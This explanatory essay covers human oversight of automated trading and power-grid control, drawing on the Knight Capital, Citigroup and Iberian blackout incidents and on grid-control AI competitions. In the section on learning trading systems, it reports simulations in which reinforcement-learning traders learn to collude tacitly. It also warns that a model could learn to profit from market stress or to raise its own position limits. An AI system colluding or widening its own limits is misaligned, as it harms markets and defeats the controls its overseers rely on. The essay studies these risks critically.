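People had several chances to limit the damage. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning an error, but nobody acted on them because Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts. Senior staff then saw large positions building up, but their monitoring program didn't display the limits, and its reports fell behind when trading was heavy. The system stayed connected to the market while staff looked for the cause. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function there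 too.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were building up, but no automatic control enforced it. The firm ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. If these grew steadily, they would have passed $2 million in about one second. Knight lost about 7 per cent of the positions' value. The same percentage loss on $2 million would have been about $140,000.

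Another simple check, comparing the orders leaving the server with those entering it, could have stopped the trading before anyone understood the fault. Other forms of run-time assurance could have done the same.

### May 2022: 711 warnings at Citigroup

At Citigroup in London, the first error was human. A trader wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units. Each unit was worth more than $7,600. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the British financial conduct regulator, describes what happened to the order:

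| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Intended sale | $58 million |
| Sale entered by mistake | $444 billion |
| Stopped by blocks that the trader couldn't override | $248 billion |
| Sent to the execution algorithm | $189 billion |
| Suspended by other controls during execution | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled the rest | $1.4 billion |

The order-entry system had hard blocks, which stopped an order, and soft blocks, which a trader could override. It listed 711 warnings in a single window that displayed only 18 lines at a time, and the trader could override all the soft warnings without scrolling down. Only 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees the bank's financial soundness.

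Soft warnings are a weak form of supervision when the person who made the error also has to judge the warning. The trader checked the order's value, but a data feed had failed and the system used a price of −1, so the value field showed −58,000,000, the digits the trader expected. A final window then showed the true value of the remaining order, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

A hard limit can catch a huge error without being precise. Citigroup's New York desk had a hard block on any basket worth more than $4 billion, but the London desk didn't. That limit is nearly 70 times the size of the intended sale, so it would rarely interfere with normal work, but it would have stopped the whole mistaken order.

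The execution algorithm also reduced the damage by spreading the sale over the day. In about 14 minutes it sold less than 1 per cent of the $189 billion, which gave the trader time to notice a strange position and cancel the order. Citigroup lost $48 million. The team that normally monitored these trades was on leave, and the team covering for it didn't act on 284 alerts about large orders. Another team raised the problem by e-mail 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order.

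People can also work around a hard limit. In an earlier incident at the bank, in 2018, an exchange rejected an order to buy about 3.5 million shares because it was too large. Staff didn't realise that the purchase was meant to match a sale of the same size. They split the order in two, and the first part went through without the sale. This pushed up the price and cost the bank $2.7 million. A limit on each order therefore needs to be combined with a limit on the total.

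### Limits before trading

The United States has required both kinds of limit since 2011. Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), covers brokers with direct access to an exchange. Their controls must be reasonably designed to block orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit, as well as orders whose price or size looks wrong or that seem to be duplicates.

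The calculation has to include orders the firm has sent but not yet completed. Suppose a firm has a limit of $10 million, positions of $8 million and unfinished purchases of $1.9 million. The system should reject a new purchase of $200,000, because the total would be $10.1 million if all the orders went through. If the system counted only the positions, it would calculate a total of $8.2 million and accept the order. Knight's position limits left out unfinished orders.

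The rule was already in force when Knight's software failed, and the company's chief executive had signed a certificate about its controls five months earlier. Knight later paid $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). Knight's reviews had mostly confirmed that existing controls worked, without considering what would happen if the order-sending software failed. A firm can find such gaps by sending deliberately wrong orders through a test copy of the whole system. The Prudential Regulation Authority criticised Citigroup for testing its systems only one at a time.

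Limits also need regular review. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, Citigroup changed one of its controls to suspend trading in a share after a price move of 15 per cent instead of 5. Nobody reviewed the setting again until after the 2022 error.

### Stopping one firm

RTS 6 requires a firm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. The firm must be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Otherwise it might have to cancel everything to stop one faulty program. The EU's financial markets regulator considers the function essential, particularly when an algorithm isn't behaving as expected (ESMA, 2017).

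Cancelling orders doesn't reverse completed trades. If Knight had used a kill function after 30 minutes, it would still have owned billions of dollars of unwanted shares. A faulty algorithm may also send new orders straight after the old ones are cancelled, so the firm has to be able to switch it off. RTS 6 requires this where necessary in stressed markets.

The people on duty need to be allowed to stop trading before they know what is wrong. Suppose a fault would cost $10 million a minute and takes five minutes to diagnose, while an unnecessary stop costs $1 million. Stopping first is cheaper if the chance of a real fault is above 2 per cent. The decision to restart suits people much better than the decision to stop, because it can wait until someone has found the cause.

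### Stopping the whole market

A market can collapse even when every firm stays within its own limits. An exchange can pause trading for everyone at once, which gives people time to reassess their strategies and algorithms time to reset.

After the flash crash, American exchanges tested a rule that paused trading in an S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. About 30 of these shares had fallen that fast on 6 May, according to *U.S. report finds one large trader triggered May 6 'flash crash'* (Gordon, 2010). Overnight trading in American share-index futures now pauses for two minutes if prices move more than 3.5 per cent within an hour, according to CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers*.

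In the daytime, market-wide halts apply to all American shares. Before 3:25 p.m., trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. The fall in May 2010 would have passed the first threshold.

Badly chosen thresholds for halting trading can make a fall worse, because investors may rush to sell before trading stops. China introduced halts at 5 and 7 per cent in January 2016, closed its share markets early twice in four days, and then suspended the rule.

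### What learning systems might change

The programs at the centre of all three cases followed rules that people had written. Learning systems might behave in ways that nobody specified, and they are becoming more common. ESMA (2026) referred to the "extended use" of AI in algorithmic trading when it published guidance for supervisors in February, but that could mean anything from a forecast that a fund manager reads to a program that places its own orders.

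Under ESMA's guidance, trading generally counts as algorithmic if a computer determines any single feature of an order, such as its price or timing, even if people intervene, according to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*. Firms therefore can't avoid the rules just by keeping a person involved. The guidance draws on a 2024 review of firms' pre-trade controls, which Deloitte's *Mind the Gaps* describes as a response to the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets.

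Central banks worry that learning systems will all react in the same way. Suppose ten firms each have a 10 per cent chance of selling $100 million of shares in a given hour. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten sell together is one in ten billion. If they all follow the same model, the chance is one in ten, although the average amount sold is the same in both cases. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in 2025 that widely shared models could lead firms to take similar positions and amplify a shock. It also said that a model could learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely.

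Most of the evidence on how such systems would interact comes from simulations. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), Alejandro Lopez-Lira had language models trade with each other in a simulated share market. The models generally followed the strategies in their instructions, which suggests that models given similar instructions could make similar trades. The simulation doesn't show how often real firms give their models similar instructions, or whether other traders would offset the effect.

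Trading programs that learn might also collude. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated traders that used reinforcement learning. The programs learned to earn more than they would have in normal competition, without communicating or being told to cooperate.

This can happen through the threat of retaliation. Suppose two programs have detected that a share is too cheap. If both buy slowly, the price stays low for longer and each earns 10 points a round. If one buys quickly, it earns 14 points in that round, but the other then does the same and both earn 7 a round from then on. Buying quickly gains 4 points once and loses 3 in every later round, so programs that learn this will keep buying slowly.

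Dou and his co-authors also found that collusion could result from poor learning. If a program loses money by chance when it trades aggressively, it may never do so again. When all the programs share this flaw, they trade cautiously and compete less.

These results show that collusion is possible under the simulation's conditions, which included many rounds between the same few programs. In a real market, a new competitor could buy quickly and take the profit. Regulators don't appear to have proved such collusion in a real market, but it would be hard to detect because the programs exchange no messages and each order could pass every pre-trade check. RTS 6 requires firms to monitor their own trading for manipulation, but an exchange or regulator would be better placed to compare several firms' behaviour.

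Language models usually respond too slowly to execute orders in milliseconds, so firms are more likely to use them for research and strategy, where people also set the trading limits. A model could reasonably suggest a new strategy, or even a lower limit, but it shouldn't be able to raise its own limit. If it could increase its maximum position from $10 million to $100 million, a single reasoning error could both create a bad trade and remove the control that would have stopped it.

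## Which power grid decisions need a human operator?

Human operators should decide how to route power around an overloaded line, which power stations should change their output, and how to restart the grid after a blackout. They usually have minutes or hours for these decisions, and a mistake can affect the whole network. Machines have to respond to short circuits, failed power stations and sudden changes in voltage, because these can cause a blackout before anyone understands what is happening.

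| Layer of control | Time scale | What happens | Use of AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective relays | Milliseconds | Switches disconnect a faulty line or machine | Usually none |
| Frequency response | Seconds | Power stations and batteries adjust their output to the grid's frequency | Usually none |
| Automatic generation control | Seconds to minutes | A central computer sends power stations new settings to restore the normal frequency | Usually none |
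| Switching and redispatch | Minutes | Operators reroute power or tell power stations to change their output | Mostly research and proposed assistants |
| Planning | Hours or longer | Staff schedule power stations, repairs and reserves | Forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine |

The three fastest layers can work without AI, as anti-lock brakes do. For example, a simple relay opens a switch if the current in a line is too high. AI is best established in planning, where staff usually have time to correct a bad forecast.

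### The first two seconds after a power station fails

In Europe, the current in the grid alternates 50 times a second, and large generators spin in step with it. If a power station fails, the other generators at first make up the missing power from the energy of their own rotation. This slows them down, so the frequency falls, at an initial rate of

Δ*P* · *f*₀ / (2 · *H* · *S*)

Here Δ*P* is the lost power, *f*₀ the normal frequency and *S* the total capacity of the generators. *H* is the number of seconds for which their rotational energy could supply power at that capacity. The formula includes a 2 because this energy is proportional to the square of their speed, so releasing 2 per cent of it lowers the frequency by only about 1 per cent.

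Suppose an isolated grid has 25 GW of generators with *H* = 4 seconds and loses 2.5 GW. The frequency starts to fall at 2.5 × 50/(2 × 4 × 25) = 0.625 Hz per second. Without any automatic response, it would fall from 50 Hz to 49 Hz in 1.6 seconds, which is barely enough time for an operator to notice the alarm. Grids in continental Europe start disconnecting customers automatically at 49 Hz.

Wind and solar plants connect to the grid through electronics and usually contribute little to *H*. If they replaced enough spinning generators to reduce *H* to 2 seconds, the frequency would reach 49 Hz in 0.8 seconds. But batteries can respond very quickly. In the original example, if they steadily increased their output to replace the whole 2.5 GW within one second, the frequency would stop falling at about 49.7 Hz. Automatic generation control could then return it to 50 Hz over a few minutes.

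### August 2003: an hour without alarms

On 14 August 2003, a blackout spread across eight American states and Ontario. It began in the area run by FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, whose control room stopped receiving new alarms at 14:14. NERC, the organisation responsible for the reliability of North American grids, reported in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) that more than 90 minutes passed before the operators began to suspect that the alarm system had failed. The control system was still collecting much valid data, according to BTW Media, but the operators didn't know that they had to check it themselves.

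Operators try to keep a grid able to survive the loss of any single line or power station, a rule known as N-1. In *August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force simulated more than 800 possible failures and found that the grid could have survived any one of them until 15:05. After a FirstEnergy line failed at that time, either of two further failures would have immediately overloaded several other lines. The rules gave operators at most 30 minutes to make the grid secure again.

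Instead, two more lines failed without the operators' knowledge. All three lines had touched trees. The operators "took no action" that might have contained the problem, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. The failures began to cascade across the region shortly after 16:00, about an hour after the first line failed.

Working alarms would have given the operators a chance, but perhaps not a good one. FirstEnergy's planning study for that summer assumed every line would be in service, and the task force could find no FirstEnergy plan for the sudden loss of the area's most important nuclear plant. A separate computer without AI could have caught the alarm failure simply by sending a test alarm every minute and alerting the operators if one didn't arrive.

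### April 2025: 78 seconds in Spain

On 28 April 2025, Spanish operators knew that the grid was unstable but ran out of time to act, whereas operators in 2003 had time but didn't know what was wrong. More than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal lost power, some for up to 16 hours. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators investigated the blackout for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. The times below come from ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the panel's final report.

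| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Power flows oscillate twice. Operators reduce exports and reconnect lines, which calms the oscillations but raises the voltage |
| 12:32:00 | Voltages start rising at many points in Spain as wind and solar plants reduce their output |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, and the grid loses 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, with a loss of 727 MW |
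| 12:33:17 | Plants in several provinces disconnect, with a loss of 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

The three disconnections removed 2,010 MW. Power Magazine reports a total loss of more than 2.5 GW in 78 seconds, which seems to include the plants that had already reduced their output. Spain was using about 25.6 GW at the time, according to Digital Substation. The loss was about the same as in the frequency example, but Spain had the support of the much larger European grid, and its problem began with voltage, not frequency. The panel's simulations suggest that more spinning generators would not have kept Spain in step with the rest of Europe.

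Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in a fixed ratio to their output, so a plant that absorbed 20 units while producing 100 MW would absorb only 10 at 50 MW. As their output fell, the plants absorbed less, just when the voltage was rising. The higher voltage made some plants disconnect and stop absorbing reactive power altogether, which raised the voltage further.

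Operators also had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but had to connect them by hand. They had disconnected some a few minutes earlier, when the oscillations lowered the voltage. At 12:32, about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was connected, and the operators had no time to connect the rest. They also had no real-time display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and the amount generators were providing, according to pv magazine.

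Automation didn't prevent the blackout either. The system that disconnects customers when the frequency falls worked as intended, but it was meant for a shortage of power. Disconnecting customers does little to reduce excessive voltage and can make it worse, because lightly loaded lines tend to have higher voltages. Automatic devices also disconnected some power plants at lower voltages than the rules allowed, which protected each plant but collectively helped bring down the grid.

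The panel recommended that grid operators control the reactors automatically and that wind and solar plants adjust their reactive power to the voltage. Neither change needs AI. For example, a controller could connect a reactor when the voltage stayed above 415 kV for two seconds and disconnect it below 395 kV. The gap between the limits would keep the reactor from switching back and forth, and a mistaken connection would be easy to reverse. According to Power Magazine, the panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, so automatic reactors would probably have helped.

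The decisions made in the half hour before the blackout are harder to automate. Operators had to recognise the two oscillations and choose a response. Their response worked, but it also raised the voltage. A person with a better display might have noticed how little room for error was left, and software that simulated the next few failures could have warned them.

### Competitions to run a simulated grid

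Rerouting power is a promising task for AI because it is cheap and there are so many ways to do it. Substations contain metal bars, called busbars, that connect lines, power stations and customers. By moving some connections to a second busbar, an operator splits the substation in two and changes the path of the current. A substation with ten connections and two busbars has 2⁹ = 512 arrangements. Two such substations have about 262,000 combinations, and three have about 134 million. At a hundredth of a second per combination, a computer would need about 44 minutes to simulate them all for two substations and more than 15 days for three.

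In 2019, RTE, which runs the French transmission grid, started a series of competitions called *Learning to Run a Power Network*. Entrants write programs, called agents, that control a simulated grid in five-minute steps. An agent can switch lines, rearrange substations and, in later competitions, change the output of power stations. If a line stays overloaded too long, it disconnects and its power shifts to other lines, which may then overload too. The run ends if any customer loses power. Most entrants use reinforcement learning, which has to be done in simulation because trial and error on a real grid could cause blackouts.

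*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 competition. One track added an opponent that disconnected heavily loaded lines, and another varied the share of renewable energy. Agents scored 0 on a week-long scenario if they did no better than an agent that did nothing, 80 if they kept the power on all week, and up to 100 if they also reduced costs.

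A team from Baidu won both tracks, with average scores of 59.26 against the opponent and 51.06 with varying renewables. The team first reduced more than 70,000 possible actions to 1,000. It then trained a neural network to propose actions, partly by making random changes to the network and keeping those that helped. Before acting, the agent simulated the best proposals and chose among them. Every other agent in the top ten also used simulation, which Marot and colleagues took as a sign that the teams didn't fully trust learning alone.

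Learning gave only a small advantage in the renewables track. The runner-up scored 49.32 with a program that used no learning and simulated a list of 200 useful actions. Every agent failed the same nine of the 24 scenarios with the opponent, most of them in winter, when demand was high. In the renewables track, every agent failed the same seven of the 24 scenarios, all with large shares of renewable energy.

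van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, trace the later winners. In 2022, the best agent used a version of AlphaZero, a method developed for board games, to search through sequences of actions before choosing one. The second and third places went to programs without learning. The 2023 winner combined a learned agent for rerouting power with conventional optimisation for adjusting power stations.

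The best recent result comes from a much smaller grid, a standard test case with 14 substations. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) applied the AlphaZero approach to it in *Learning to Run Power Networks*. Their best agent kept the grid operating for an average of 98.43 per cent of each four-week run, against 10.5 per cent for an agent that did nothing. It did best with the simplest reward, which depended only on whether the grid survived.

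An average of 98.43 per cent sounds better than it is. If failures came halfway through a run on average, about 3 per cent of runs would end in failure, or one failure every two and a half years of operation. The test months may be harder than ordinary ones, since a grid left alone in them soon fails. But real networks have thousands of nodes, as Zetto and colleagues acknowledge, and this result doesn't show how the agent would perform on one.

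### How far the competitions are from a control room

Real operators follow the N-1 rule, but the basic competition rules only require the grid to survive its present conditions. Van der Sar and colleagues tested the effect of this difference on a grid with 14 substations. One type of agent survived 97 per cent of the time without attacks, but only about 5 per cent of the time when an opponent disconnected lines. Training against the opponent raised this to just 7 per cent. Some of the attacks may be impossible to survive on a grid that small, but the results show that a good score without attacks is weak evidence that an agent can handle them.

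The simulator also controls voltage and balances generation with demand automatically, so an agent could win the competition without learning anything about the problem that caused the Iberian blackout. Agents receive complete and correct measurements, whereas Spanish operators couldn't observe most rooftop solar panels, many of which appear to have disconnected as the voltage rose.

The agents can still be useful despite these gaps. Marot and colleagues report that the best ones found sequences of switching actions that seemed beyond human operators. An operator who received such a plan could check it in a detailed simulator before using it. The competition's organisers wanted to develop agents that assist operators in this way, not a fully autonomous grid.

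### What an assistant could do

RTE's researchers described such an assistant in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020). At the time, operators watched dozens of screens, worked out solutions mostly by hand and tested them in a simulator. The proposed assistant would combine the screens into one interface that ranked the problems needing attention and recommended actions. It would also look several hours ahead, because switching a line is quick but starting a power station can take hours.

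The RTE researchers rejected full autonomy because, they argued, only people could provide the coordination, responsibility and explanations that a grid needs. Coordination and explanation may become easier to automate as AI improves. Responsibility is a legal matter, and a country could choose to hold a grid company responsible for its software. The company would still need evidence that the software was safe, which the competitions don't provide.

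*Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) adapts an agent trained for autonomous control into an assistant. The program monitors the grid for overloads and failed lines, recommends several actions and predicts their effects, which the operator can examine before confirming one. It produces recommendations in less than three seconds, so if a line could safely stay overloaded for 15 minutes, the operator would have nearly all of that time to check the plan. The assistant would have been of little use in the last 22 seconds before Spain's grid lost synchronism with the rest of Europe's, because the operator would have had too little time to check its recommendations.

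An assistant could also ask for help when it has no good solution. The 2021 competition rewarded agents for warning an operator shortly before they failed, and gave a higher score if they identified the right part of the grid. A limit on warnings discouraged agents from raising an alarm whenever a line was heavily loaded. This is a form of deferral, but the operator receives a deteriorating grid instead of a single case, so the warning must leave time for a handover.

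AI4REALNET, a European research project, is developing AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control, including systems that work with human operators. A control-room trial of any such system should compare operators working alone, the software alone and the two together. It should include failures that were not in the software's training, and cases where the recommendation looks reasonable but is wrong. Otherwise the trial would miss automation bias, the tendency of operators to trust the software even when it is wrong.

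### Is the grid becoming too complex for people?

The strongest argument for more autonomy is that running the grid is becoming too much work for human operators. van der Sar and colleagues cite projections that energy consumption in the Netherlands will grow by 30 per cent between 2024 and 2033, while the share of energy sources that operators can control falls by about 40 per cent. Marot and colleagues expected operators to have to consider 100 to 1,000 times as much data. If people had to approve every action, they might pay power stations to change their output when they could have rerouted power cheaply.

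This argument supports automating some decisions before others. For example, software could return a substation to its normal arrangement if a simulation showed that the grid would remain secure after any single failure. An operator could quickly reverse the change. Disconnecting a city to save the rest of the grid is much harder to justify without a person making the decision, unless there are only seconds to act. In that case, people should decide in advance which districts the system will disconnect.

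Rare events are a reason not to give software the whole task, but only a weak reason to rely on people instead. The Iberian blackout was the first of its kind in Europe, so neither software agents nor operators had earlier examples to learn from. People can reason from physics about something new if they have time, as they did with the oscillations. A cascade that lasts seconds is too quick for that and needs automatic protection designed for a wide range of failures.

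Cyberattacks are a reason to limit what any one controller can do. In December 2015, attackers took over control computers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Staff restored power within hours by going to substations and operating the switches by hand. If an autonomous controller could operate every switch in a country, an attacker who took it over, or fed it false measurements, could do far more damage. A separate monitor could block dangerous commands, but it would need measurements that the attacker hadn't falsified.

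Manual recovery depends on people who know the grid well. Marot and colleagues warn that operators could lose that knowledge if they came to rely on an assistant's recommendations. An operator already needs months to learn an unfamiliar part of the grid.

The restoration of the Spanish grid shows how demanding this work can be. Operators had to start some power stations without outside electricity, build small grids around them and join these together. Several attempts failed, and staff had to bring in power from neighbouring areas instead. Telephone systems at some local grid companies and power plants also stopped working. Spain's transmission grid was fully back at about 4:00 the next morning. The panel recommended testing power station restarts realistically and holding joint restoration exercises, both at least every three years.
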